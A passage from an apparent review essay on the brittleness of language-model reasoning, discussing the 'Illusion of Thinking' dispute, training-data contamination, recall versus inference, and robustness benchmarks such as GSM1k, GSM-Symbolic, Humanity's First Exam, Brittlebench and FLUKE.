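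DeepSeek R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini solved many of the smaller puzzles, but beyond a certain size each model's accuracy fell almost to zero. On Tower of Hanoi, the drop began at seven or eight disks. Around that point the models' reasoning also got shorter, although they were well below their token limits. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple suggested that current methods may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

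Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the tests. Lawsen credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing. The reply's clearest point was that Shojaee and colleagues had marked models wrong on River Crossing puzzles that have no solution, those with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed those cases. They add that the models mostly failed with as few as three pairs, where a solution takes only 11 crossings.

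Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of tokens. A move takes about ten tokens to write. Twelve disks need 4,095 moves, or about 41,000 tokens, and thirteen need about 82,000, more than the limit of 64,000. But accuracy collapsed at around eight disks, where the list of moves needs only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen conceded this and proposed that the models stopped early, citing a reply that broke off "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early may explain unfinished lists, but it can't explain wrong moves, and Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks the first error came at around move 40.

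Small errors could also add up. Lawsen calculates that a model with 99.99% accuracy per token has about a 37% chance of writing 10,000 tokens without an error. Yet the results don't fit a constant error rate very well. A rate high enough to produce a first error around move 40 would ruin roughly half of all 31-move solutions, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time. It also got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but fewer than 50 with twelve, so each step apparently became less reliable as the puzzle grew.

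To rule out unlucky sampling, Shojaee and colleagues reran DeepSeek R1 at a temperature of zero. It still collapsed at 8 disks on Tower of Hanoi, and in Blocks World, their version of Blocksworld, it collapsed at 4 blocks instead of 30. They conclude that sampling did not cause the failures, since it had helped. But the Blocks World result shows that a technical setting can greatly change a model's apparent limit. Lawsen also objects that the Blocks World prompt asked for the shortest solution, which is much harder than finding one of any length, although the scoring program accepted either.

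Lawsen asked several models to write a program that solves Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and reports very high accuracy, but ran too few trials for firm statistics. A model that can write the program has the method, but may not have worked it out itself, because the program is a standard textbook exercise. Shojaee and colleagues had put the method in the prompt for Tower of Hanoi and for a less familiar puzzle with checkers, and the models did no better.

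Both findings suggest that the models had trouble carrying out a method they knew or could read. The remaining disagreement is about whether reasoning includes carrying out hundreds of steps without a mistake. Shojaee and colleagues compare a model using a program to a student using software in an integration exam. Lawsen thinks the test measured typing rather than reasoning. Comparing the models with people would help, since many people who know the method would lose their place in a list of 255 moves.

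Newer models, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro with its success on unpublished planning problems, have made the talk of fundamental barriers less convincing.

### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that failing an easy problem, even on a fair test, does not necessarily show that a model has low general ability. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. Because there are a great many possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to weigh them against one another, they reject the idea of a single scale from less to more intelligent.

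Without such a scale, a mistake that no human would make shows a blind spot but doesn't place a system far below people. People have blind spots too, such as being fooled by optical illusions, and nobody treats those as proof that humans lack general intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI systems to have different blind spots because these systems work so differently from brains. They also argue that a high score on an IQ test doesn't show that a model has broad abilities.

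This objection is sound against anyone who concludes from the car-wash question that language models aren't intelligent. It is weaker against Ullman, who made a claim about one specific ability. It also does little to reassure a user who needs to know whether a model will notice what an errand requires. A tendency to miss unstated constraints could matter a great deal in practical advice, whatever the model's general ability. Many failures of one kind are better evidence of such a tendency than a single odd answer.

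### Failures that remain on fair tests

CORE-100 nearly meets all three conditions, because human raters agreed on the answers and the models only had to pick one of two options. Even so, GPT-5.4 missed the constraint in about half of its answers to the presence scenarios, the type that includes the car-wash problem.

The format is an unlikely cause, because GPT-5.4 missed no constraints in the other scenario types, which used the same format. The wording is also an unlikely cause, since the raters had little trouble with it. By Firestone's reasoning about Nim Chimpsky, a difference that remains after the obvious obstacles are removed probably reflects something about the model.

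Those who blame the test can still point out that the raters were trained and had helped to select the scenarios, whereas Rapidata's respondents had only two buttons and little time. Researchers could settle this by giving the presence scenarios to new people, once under the conditions of the Rapidata poll and once with time to think. If people with time to think chose "walk" about as often as GPT-5.4 did, the failures would come largely from the questions.

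## Telling recall from inference when the training data are unknown

Even a fair test doesn't show whether a question was in a model's training data, and researchers usually can't check because developers rarely publish that data. A model that answers a well-known question correctly may have worked out the answer or learned it from a web page. Success on a variant is better evidence of inference only if nobody had already published the variant. Failure is also ambiguous, because a model that normally works out its answers can still make mistakes.

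*Contamination* is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. A correct answer to a contaminated question is much weaker evidence of inference than other correct answers, because the model may have recalled it.

### How much a correct answer shows

Take an invented example. One model can only recall. It answers 95% of the variants it has stored and, by guessing, 20% of the rest. Another model infers, and it answers 90% of all variants. If the recall-only model has stored 10% of the variants, its success rate is

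0.10 × 95% + 0.90 × 20% = 27.5%.

A correct answer is then 90 ÷ 27.5 ≈ 3.3 times as likely to come from the inferring model. If the recall-only model has stored 80% of the variants, it gets 80% right, and a correct answer is almost no evidence of which model gave it.

| Share of variants stored | Recall-only model's success rate | A success favours inference by | A failure favours recall by |
|---|---|---|---|
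| 10% | 27.5% | 3.3 to 1 | 7 to 1 |
| 80% | 80% | 1.1 to 1 | 2 to 1 |

Someone who at first thought recall and inference equally likely would be 77% confident of inference after one success in the top row, but only 53% confident after one success in the bottom row. In both rows a failure is more informative than a success, because a model that infers the answer rarely fails.

Asking more questions helps much less when the model has stored most of them. If each variant is stored independently of the others, ten consecutive correct answers favour inference by about 140,000 to 1 in the top row but by 3.2 to 1 in the bottom row, slightly less than a single correct answer does in the top row.

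Assuming that test items leak independently is also generous, because test sets often sit online as a single file. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model has stored the whole set and a 90% chance that it has stored none of it. Ten correct answers then favour inference over recall by only about 6 to 1, since one leak would explain all ten, and a longer perfect run wouldn't raise that ratio. The researcher has to find out whether the set leaked, or write a new one.

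### Freshly written questions

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren that OpenAI released publicly in 2021. In one of them, James writes a three-page letter to two friends twice a week, and the question is how many pages he writes in a year. By 2024 the best models were scoring over 95%, and many people suspected that the problems had leaked into training data.

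Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, tested this suspicion with a new problem set, GSM1k. Writers at Scale AI read three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones that needed a similar number of steps, without using any language model. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded any problem where the solver's answer differed from it. They also removed problems until the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K. Of 2,108 problems, 1,205 remained.

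If the new problems were harder, scores on them would be lower even if the old problems had not leaked, so the researchers compared the difficulty of the two sets. People asked to pick the one new problem from a group with four old ones succeeded 22% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones.

Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems. Models in Microsoft's Phi family and the Mistral family did worse on them at almost every size. The strongest models of the time, including those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, showed little or no drop.

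A model that only recalled answers would have lost far more. The hypothetical model falls from 95% to 20% when it has stored none of the answers. Phi-2 lost 6% and still solved more than half of the new problems. Stored answers therefore explain only a small part of these scores, even for the models with the largest drops.

The strongest models may have avoided a drop in score because their developers removed test questions from the training data, or because the models could solve such problems whether or not they had seen them. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score did not drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for its largest model alone.

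A model can't have memorized the answer to a new problem, but it may have memorized a method for solving it. GSM1k also compares average scores on two different sets of problems, so it can't show how changing one fact in a familiar question affects a model's answer.

### The same problem with new names and numbers

Templates can help tell recall from inference when the training data are unknown. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 times. One problem asks for the cost of an hour-long phone call at $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, which is $31. A model that had only memorized "31" would still be right if only the names changed, but wrong if the prices did.

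Most of the 25 models lost more accuracy when the numbers changed than when the names did. For 21 of them, the score on the original 100 problems was on the high side of the range of scores on the new versions. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest contamination as one explanation. They also think models copy reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

They also point to how much the scores varied. Google's Gemma2-9B scored over 12 points higher on its best set of 100 problems than on its worst, and Phi-3.5-mini about 15. But a model that gets 80% of problems right, with its errors scattered at random, would typically show a gap of about 18 points between the best and worst of 50 sets. Reusing the same templates would reduce that gap somewhat. The spread shows only that errors depend on the particular names and numbers, since a model that always solved some templates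 and always failed the rest would get the same score on every set.

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations*, criticised the study's statistics as part of a broader case for better analysis of such tests. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, then reran 20 of the models with an analysis that allows some templates to be harder than others. Only eight models showed a statistically significant change between the original problems and the new versions.

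They also found that the new versions contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep the ranges similar. Language models make more mistakes with longer numbers, and after an adjustment for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight models. The larger numbers also weaken the finding about 21 of 25 models. All the models answered the same 100 originals, so one difference between the sets could have affected them all. The odds of a result that lopsided would be about 1 in 2,000 if each model were an independent coin toss, but the shared questions make that assumption doubtful.

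The reanalysis still gives evidence of a drop. Eight of the 20 tests were significant at the usual 5% threshold, and chance alone would produce about one. The non-significant results are only weak evidence against a drop, because 100 original problems are too few to detect a small one reliably.

Its most useful finding is that different models seem to have failed for different reasons. Phi-2's gap vanished when it wrote a short program and a computer did the calculation, so it could apparently set up the problems but made arithmetic mistakes. Arithmetic may not be its only weakness, since it also did worse on GSM1k, where the answers were of similar size. For Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B, large numbers did not explain the gap, and Długosz and colleagues found no better explanation than patterns learned in training. But the gap for these models also disappeared when the researchers reworded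 the worked examples in the prompt, so sensitivity to format is another possible explanation. All 20 models are small and old by current standards.

### Details that should make no difference

The best-known result in *GSM-Symbolic* comes from a different change, adding a detail that doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

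Every model did worse when a problem included an irrelevant remark, and Phi-3-mini's accuracy dropped by more than 65%. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the training data contained many problems in which a similar remark called for a subtraction. If so, the models were recalling a procedure rather than a specific answer, and a search for leaked questions would not have detected this.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) attributes the drop in accuracy to flawed questions. Apple had not released this part of its data, so the replication used Claude Opus 4.6 to write new distracting details for problems from the original study. Accuracy again fell sharply when GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered them. GPT-5.5 then judged which details were irrelevant and kept only 117 of 945. It rejected, for example, a remark that three of a player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed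 as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers", which could well change the total. On the remaining questions, accuracy fell by zero to two points, and none of the drops was distinguishable from chance.

A test with 117 questions could miss a drop of a few points, but it would not miss one as large as GPT-4o's in the original study, from 94.9% to 63.0%. The main weakness is the filter. GPT-5.5 kept 12% of the details and a second model, Claude Opus, kept 36%, their judgements agreed poorly, and no people rated the details. A language model may call a detail ambiguous because details of that kind mislead language models, and removing them would make any model look better. However, the losses also disappeared under the more lenient filter.

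The original study has some evidence that ambiguity isn't the whole explanation. Mirzadeh and colleagues gave two small models, Llama-3-8B and a Phi-3 model, eight worked examples in which the correct solution ignored an irrelevant detail. Someone who had subtracted the small kiwis only because they assumed the questioner mentioned them for a reason would have learned from these examples to ignore such details. Llama-3-8B did no better with the examples, and Phi-3 did slightly worse. Both explanations may be right. The small models of 2024 may have been following a habit, while the models of 2026 may make mistakes mainly when the added details could matter.

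### Testing whether a text was in the training data

Instead of writing new questions, a researcher can look for signs that a model has seen the old ones. Models tend to give higher probabilities to text from their training data. Zhang and colleagues measured this for GSM8K with the average

(1 ÷ *c*) × Σᵢ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | all earlier tokens),

where *x*ᵢ is each token of a problem in turn and *c* is the number of characters. Dividing by the number of characters makes models with different tokens comparable. A score closer to zero means that the model found the text less surprising.

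Models that assigned higher likelihood to GSM8K problems tended to have larger drops in accuracy on GSM1k, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Mixtral-8x22b assigned the GSM8K problems the lowest likelihood of any model and its instruction-trained version assigned them the highest, yet the two had similar drops. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B had one of the largest drops, although it did not assign the problems an especially high likelihood. Its developers had trained it with feedback on individual solution steps, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this feedback conveyed the correct chains of reasoning even if the problems themselves never appeared in the training data.

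A similar test gives the model the start of a text and checks whether it can finish it word for word. This works badly for short, ordinary sentences. Almost any model will continue "The car wash is 50 meters away. Should I walk or" with "drive", whether or not the question was in its training data. The test can mislead even with longer passages. *Reason to Rote* (Du, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Ken Liu and others in which models completed, word for word, texts that were not in their training data.

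These tests can also miss contamination. A translated or reworded copy of a problem could teach a model the answer without making the original wording much more predictable. The tests can therefore support a suspicion of contamination but can't rule it out.

### Models with published training data

A few developers publish their training data, so anyone can search it for the question. The developers of Llemma, an open mathematics model, found a very small number of GSM8K problems in theirs. Llemma also assigned high probability to GSM8K problems, so the probability test would have flagged it. But Zhang and colleagues measured hardly any drop in its accuracy on the new problems, so the slight contamination had evidently done little to raise its GSM8K score.

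Finding a question in the training data doesn't prove that the model recalled the answer. A search for exact wording misses paraphrases, so finding no match doesn't prove that the model inferred the answer. It also misses habits such as subtracting the small kiwis, which the model would have learned from thousands of other problems.

Researchers can instead count how often the elements of a problem occur. Mirzadeh and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Razeghi and others, which found that test performance correlated with frequency in the training data. A model might, for instance, multiply by 24 more reliably than by 23 because many texts convert days into hours. This is consistent with McCoy and colleagues' results on common and rare ciphers, although they had to estimate which ciphers were common without access to the training data.

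A correlation between accuracy and frequency is hard to interpret, though. Common numbers are often small or round, which makes the arithmetic easier. Practice also improves real skill, and a child who has drilled the times tables will be better at common products but can still multiply other numbers. The correlation rules out a model that applies one general procedure equally well to every problem, but it doesn't show that the model looks answers up.

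Dziri and others (2023), whom Mirzadeh and colleagues also cite, broke problems down into networks of smaller calculations and looked for those networks in the training data. Complete pieces of the calculation appeared there much more often for problems that models got right than for problems they got wrong. This suggests that models reuse pieces of procedure, as Math-Shepherd may have done. Such a model could solve many problems that nobody had written down, but it would have trouble when a problem needed an unfamiliar combination of steps.

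### Recall that depends on inference

Du and colleagues tested whether recall and inference are separate, as in the invented example, by training small models from scratch on data they controlled completely. One model learned to add four-digit numbers from 40,000 sums, 5% of which had random wrong answers. For example, the training data might give 3012 + 2473 as 7143 instead of 5485. No method of addition produces 7143, so the model could only give that answer by memorising it.

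Wrong answers make recall visible. When a memorised answer is correct, it looks the same as a calculated one.

The model learned to add before it memorised the wrong answers in its training data. After 4,000 training steps, it gave the correct answers to nearly all the sums that had been given wrong ones, though it had never seen those correct answers. By the end of training, it reproduced the wrong answers almost perfectly while still adding new numbers correctly.

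The researchers then read the model's preferred first digit at each layer. On the corrupted sums, the model had partly worked out the right answer by layer 2, where it preferred the correct digit about half the time and the memorised one about a tenth of the time. At layer 3 it replaced that answer, preferring the memorised digit almost always.

To answer questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", another model had to work out that Adam's mentor is Drew and that Drew has a crush on Helen. A memorised wrong answer doesn't require Drew, because the model could go directly from the question to the stored name. Yet when the researchers removed the information about Drew from the model's activations, it became much worse at giving the memorised answers too, which shows that recall depended partly on the intermediate step of the inference.

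Du and colleagues also found how the adding model stored its exceptions. It had learned neurons that respond to ranges of results, much like the arithmetic rules that Nikankin and colleagues found in larger models. The model memorised the wrong answer 6108 for 3536 + 4028 (the correct answer is 7564) by sharply reducing one such neuron's response to that sum while leaving the neuron's general pattern in place. When the researchers restored the neurons' earlier activity, the model largely lost the memorised answers but could still add.

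If large models work similarly, showing that a model has memorised an answer doesn't show that it can't work the answer out. A small edit to the problem might even stop the model from recalling the memorised answer, so that it gives the calculated one instead. But the models studied had at most eight layers, learned one task each and wrote no intermediate steps. They had also learned a reliable method before they memorised anything, which a chat assistant may not have done for errands involving cars. Du and colleagues note that in other experiments networks have memorised first and generalised later.

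### After a question spreads online

The car-wash question became much less useful as a test once it was famous. Li and colleagues date Kévin's post to 15 February 2026 and Wunderlich's results to 19 February, so within four days anyone could read the question with the right answer and the reason for it. Hundreds of comments, news articles and at least one public collection of car-wash test prompts followed. A model trained on web pages published after that date may have learned "drive" from any of them.

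Publicity about a question can affect a model's answers in other ways. Developers can deliberately add similar examples to the training data, or choose the version of a model that does best on well-known questions. A chatbot that searches the web can find discussion of the question while answering.

None of this explains the early successes. Claude Opus 4.6 answered correctly in all ten of Wunderlich's runs, which took place too soon after the post for the model to have been trained on the discussion of it. An earlier version of the problem, about a repair shop, was already online, but one obscure post is unlikely to have produced such a consistent result.

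Li and colleagues warn that the viral question may have inflated later models' accuracy on Active questions. They expect paired scoring to correct for this only partly, because a model could learn different things from the publicity. For example, a model might previously have chosen "drive" 30% of the time for washing the car and 10% for buying a gift card.

| What the model learns | "Drive" for washing the car | "Drive" for the gift card | Selectivity |
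|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 10% | 0.2 |
| To say "drive" whenever a question mentions a car wash | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| To say "drive" in reply to the famous wording | 100% | 10% | 0.9 |
| That the car has to be where the washing happens | 100% | 10% | 0.9 |

A researcher can't tell a memorised reply from an understanding of the errand using the pair alone, so other scenarios of the same type are also needed. In July 2026, five months after the question spread, models still got the scenario about new tyres wrong more than half the time on average. If they had been trained on discussion of the original question, they didn't reliably apply what they learned to the new scenario. But the companies don't say whether the models were trained on it, so we can't use this result to measure the effect of publicity.

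A better measurement would compare models trained before and after February 2026 on both the famous question and unpublished questions of the same type. Suppose that accuracy rose from 20% to 95% on the famous question and from 25% to 45% on the unpublished ones. General improvement, or learning from the famous question that transferred to similar ones, would account for about 20 points of the rise, and the remaining 55 would be specific to the famous question. Researchers would have to make this comparison while the older models were still available. Li and colleagues note that DeepSeek already planned to retire the name they used to access DeepSeek R1.

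### Why private questions stop being private

Keeping questions secret doesn't fully protect them, because researchers normally have to send them to a company's computers to test its model. Zhang and colleagues thought that companies typically don't train on such material, but in case some did, they held back a few extra problems that no model had received. A model that did well on GSM1k but badly on the extra problems would be suspected of having trained on GSM1k, although so few problems could reveal only a large difference.

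Keeping a test secret also makes its results harder to check. Nobody outside Apple could inspect the irrelevant details behind the 65% drop, so people debating whether those details were ambiguous had to rely on imitations. Zhang and colleagues tried to limit this problem by promising to publish GSM1k when three unrelated open models reached 95% or in June 2025, whichever came first.

Templates can generate problems with new numbers indefinitely, but anyone can also use a public template to generate training problems. A model trained on thousands of them will do well on the next one, which differs only in its numbers. A private test set loses value even if no question leaks, because a developer who learns each model version's score can keep the version that scores highest.

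CORE-100 shows a way to make fresh pairs checkable without releasing them early. Before testing any model on a batch of scenarios, Li and colleagues recorded the batch's *hash*, a short code that a program computes from a text and that changes if the text does. Others can later use the hash to confirm that nobody rewrote the questions after seeing the answers. But the researchers are releasing all 100 scenarios with people's preferred answers, so a high score from a model trained after the release could reflect recall rather than inference, as could a correct answer about the car wash.

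## Whether the failures shrink as models improve

Newer models may pass famous trick questions only because they have trained on the answers, and people who search long enough will find new questions that the models fail. Neither result shows much about whether models are becoming less brittle.

One prediction is that larger models with better training will fail fewer variants of every kind, including unpublished ones. Another is that brittleness will persist in systems that learn as language models do. On this view, training fixes the failures people notice, but others appear elsewhere about as often. Researchers could test these predictions by writing new questions by the same method every year, without selecting them for difficulty, and counting how many each year's models fail. Most of the evidence instead compares stronger and weaker models on a single set of questions.

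*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) separates failures that could disappear from failures that could not. If R* is the best reliability any model could reach on a task, then

1 − R* = resolvable gap + subjective gap.

Each gap is the fraction of the uncertainty about the correct output that some missing context would remove. The resolvable gap comes from context with a definite value, so adding that context to the prompt closes the gap. The subjective gap comes from context with no definite value, so no model or prompt can close it. The question of whether a car has to be at the car wash has a definite answer, which most people can supply. By this reasoning the car-wash failure need not be permanent, but we can't infer from that what training will achieve.

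### Sixteen correct answers

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary questions, some with pictures. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a photograph have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four. Each family has a seed question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

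The exam (HFE for short) measures consistency with a score called family pass⁴. A model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on each of four attempts, or sixteen correct answers in total. The top five models got 96% to 98% of answers right on a single try, but their family pass⁴ averaged 85.8%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, getting 97.8% of answers right on a single try and earning credit for 92.4% of families.

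The models answered each question six times. The usual way to get a four-attempt score from six answers is to calculate how often four of them, drawn at random, would all be right. Kelly and colleagues presumably did this, since their score builds on an earlier one that is calculated this way. If five of the six answers are right, only 5 of the 15 possible draws avoid the wrong one, so a single wrong answer can reduce a family's credit by two-thirds.

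Even so, the scores are much higher than they would be if errors were independent. A model that is right 97% of the time would then complete a family only

0.97¹⁶ ≈ 61%

of the time, compared with the actual average of 85.8%. For Astra, independent errors would give about 70% instead of 92.4%. The errors must therefore cluster in certain families.

However, the models don't always fail those families. All of the top five scored 100% on *family pass@4*, a looser score that measures whether a model can solve a family within four attempts. Astra got 2.2% of its answers wrong and lost 7.6% of the family credit. Even if all its errors fell in the families it lost, it would have got only about 29% of its answers there wrong (2.2 ÷ 7.6). Someone who asks it one of these questions three times may well get two correct answers and then a wrong one.

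Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, warns that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy can still fail most multi-step tasks because small errors compound. At 97% accuracy per step, the chance of finishing without an error falls below half after 23 steps, assuming the errors are independent. If the errors instead cluster around certain weak skills, the model would complete many long tasks without error but often fail those that need one of these skills.

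### Peak ability and consistency

Family pass@4 measures a model's peak ability, and family pass⁴ measures its consistency. Across 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, the share of families a model could solve ranged only from 98.5% to 100%, while the share it solved consistently ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%.

The stronger models were far more consistent on the same questions, which favours the first prediction. But near-perfect peak scores can come partly from guessing. On a question with two possible answers, a model that guesses will be right at least once in four attempts about 94% of the time. Some of the weaker models' correct answers may therefore reflect luck rather than inconsistent ability.

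### Questions chosen because models failed them

Kelly and colleagues began with elementary errors that people had shared on X and Reddit. They sorted about 500 trial questions into 23 narrow skills, then wrote new seed questions for each skill. A seed question had to be easy to explain, solvable without special knowledge, and surprising when a leading model got it wrong. At least one of five models also had to get it wrong at least once in four attempts.

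That last filter is lenient. The five models gave 20 answers to each question in total, so a question that each model gets right 95% of the time would still have about a 64% chance of passing (1 − 0.95²⁰). HFE therefore probably mixes questions that expose lasting weaknesses with questions that one model happened to get wrong.

The filter also favours newer models. Kelly and colleagues chose the seed questions in May and June 2026 based on errors made by models of that time, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Comparing either of these with a later model on HFE would overstate progress, because the later model's errors did not affect which questions were chosen.

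HFE also cannot show how often models fail in ordinary use. In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, Zhao (2026) distinguishes tests that look for faults from tests that estimate reliability. A reliability test should represent particular users' tasks, even though it may uncover fewer new faults. HFE is closer to a search for faults, although its subtitle refers to measuring the "reliability floor".

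Google DeepMind plans to continue the search. Rojas reports a public competition, open until 15 December, for everyday questions that current models get wrong, which may shape later versions of the exam. If each version replaces solved questions with new failures, scores could stay below 100% indefinitely even as failures became rarer in everyday use. People might then take the steady supply of failures as support for the second prediction, when it came from how the exam was compiled.

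The human results also make the exam look less elementary. At least three of four raters answered every seed question correctly, but Faisal reports that they averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, lower than the top models' scores. To compare consistency fairly, the same people would need to answer all the variants several times.

### Mostly errors of sight

Visual perception errors account for 73% of the wrong answers on HFE. Models misjudged a position, direction or path in 31% of all wrong answers and miscounted objects in 23%. Pictures accompany 58% of the questions, so the error rate on these was at least roughly twice the rate on text-only questions.

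HFE provides much less evidence about physical reasoning. Only 4 of its 136 families concern common sense and basic physics, such as gravity and whether hidden objects still exist. The variants within a family also keep the same logic, so HFE has no equivalent of the gift-card question, and a model could over-apply hidden constraints without lowering its score.

*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) tests everyday physical situations more directly. People and models both do well when asked what happens to soup on a stove, which gets warmer, but less well when asked about soup on a table, and the study found similar inconsistencies in both. The models it tested also made much the same errors as one another. This counts against the first prediction, because different models should make different errors if incomplete training were the only cause. The models may share errors because their developers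 train them on similar text, written by people who reason in the same uneven way.

People's errors clustered as well. When participants answered the same questions a second time, those who had first got a question wrong were an estimated 3.84 times as likely to get it wrong again.

### Typing errors and extra punctuation

Changes that preserve a question's meaning are a simpler test of the two predictions, because a competent reasoner's answers should stay the same. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) applied such changes to widely used tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The changes were typing errors, split or merged words, stray punctuation or blank lines around the prompt, added emotional phrases or a persona, and rewording by GPT-4o.

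The table shows how many percentage points each model lost, on average, across six multiple-choice tests under the most harmful change of each kind.

| Model | Word-level errors | Punctuation or spaces around the prompt | Added phrases or personas | Rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
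| Qwen3-8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Romanou and colleagues conclude that these results challenge the idea that scale removes brittleness. The table supports this conclusion for word-level errors, where the loss falls only from 9.4 to 7.1 points between the small and large versions of Llama 3.1. The results for the other changes fit the first prediction better. With stray punctuation, the larger Llama lost half as much as the smaller one, and the two commercial models lost less than 2 points. Size doesn't reliably predict robustness, though, since Qwen3-8B did worse with stray punctuation than the smaller Qwen3-4B.

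All these figures are probably somewhat too high. Each model answered each version only once, so picking the most harmful of several changes also selects for chance errors.

### Dividing variation between question and wording

A model's answers can vary because some questions are hard for it or because its success depends on the wording. Let *Y* be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Brittlebench divides the variance of *Y* into two parts:

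Var(*Y*) = (variance between questions in the share of wordings answered correctly) + (average variance between wordings of the same question)

Suppose a model always answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, always fails 10, and answers the last 10 correctly in half of their wordings. Its accuracy is 85%, so the total variance is 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275. Each of the last 10 questions has a variance of 0.25 between wordings, and the rest have none, so the average over all 100 questions is 0.025. Wording therefore accounts for 0.025 ÷ 0.1275, or about 20% of the total variance.

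By this measure, wording accounted for roughly half of the variation in most open models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. Each model answered only once, so some of the effect attributed to wording may be sampling variation, and Romanou and colleagues treat their figures as upper limits.

The share can also rise when a model improves. Suppose the model in the example learns to answer nine of the ten questions it always failed, and nothing else changes. Its accuracy rises to 94%, and the total variance falls to 0.0564. The ten questions whose answers depend on wording are unchanged, but they now account for 44% of that variance. A rising share could therefore look like growing brittleness even though no more answers depend on wording than before. Romanou and colleagues make a related point about MMLU and GPQA, two knowledge tests on which wording explains more than half the variation.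 They argue that many models have reached similar levels on these tests, so the models now differ mainly in how well they cope with changes in wording.

### Which changes larger models resist

*FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) included both changes that preserve meaning and changes that affect it. The researchers altered spelling, grammar, style and dialect, and negated statements, for example by changing "They were afraid of the robots" to "They were not afraid of the robots". Human annotators checked whether the correct answer had changed in the classification tasks, and the researchers checked the tasks in which models wrote their answers.

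They found that larger models coped better only with surface changes such as spelling. Models were generally more sensitive to fluent changes in grammar and style than to corrupted letters, and especially sensitive to negation. This is the better evidence for the second prediction, because negation, like the gift-card edit, changes an important fact with a few words. However, the tasks were mostly about language, such as working out who a pronoun refers to. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and GPT-5, all now at least a year old.

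The results of FLUKE and Brittlebench appear to conflict on which changes do the most harm, since Brittlebench found that corrupted words hurt most models much more than rewording did. Part of the reason may be that GPT-4o wrote Brittlebench's rewordings, and language models tend to write standard sentences that other models handle easily, while FLUKE's fluent changes included slang and Singaporean English. Brittlebench also excluded any change that altered the correct answer, which ruled out most negations.

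FLUKE's scoring has a weakness of its own. If *o*ᵢ is 1 when a model answers the original version of item *i* correctly and 0 when it doesn't, and *m*ᵢ is the same for the modified version, then the *unrobustness* score is

U = (100 ÷ N) × Σᵢ |*m*ᵢ − *o*ᵢ|.

The score, U, counts every switch between right and wrong. A model that fails both versions of every question gets a perfect 0. A model with 90% accuracy and errors scattered at random gets 18 (100 × 2 × 0.9 × 0.1), even if the changes to the questions have no effect on it. Differences in U between models can therefore partly reflect differences in accuracy or sampling.

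### Where longer reasoning helps

On HFE, extra reasoning helped much more with text and symbols than with pictures. This makes sense if the model misreads the picture, because it then reasons from the wrong facts. The success of reasoning models on written planning problems fits this pattern.

Reasoning does less to protect a model from corrupted wording. Romanou and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write out its steps on questions with typing errors, missing small words or extra spaces. Writing out the steps corrected about 2.4 answers for each new error it caused, but it reduced the loss from corrupted wording by only about 15%, from 2.79 points to 2.38. The corrupted wording also made the written reasoning worse, as graded by GPT-5.

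In FLUKE, the reasoning models GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 were less robust than ordinary models on some tasks. Training for reasoning therefore doesn't seem to guarantee stability, although the scoring problem makes this result less certain. The evidence on hidden constraints is mixed. Reasoning greatly helped Grok-4.1 with the car-wash question, but the study that found thinking harmful on Removed questions may have had a grading fault.

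### From under 1% to 62.7%

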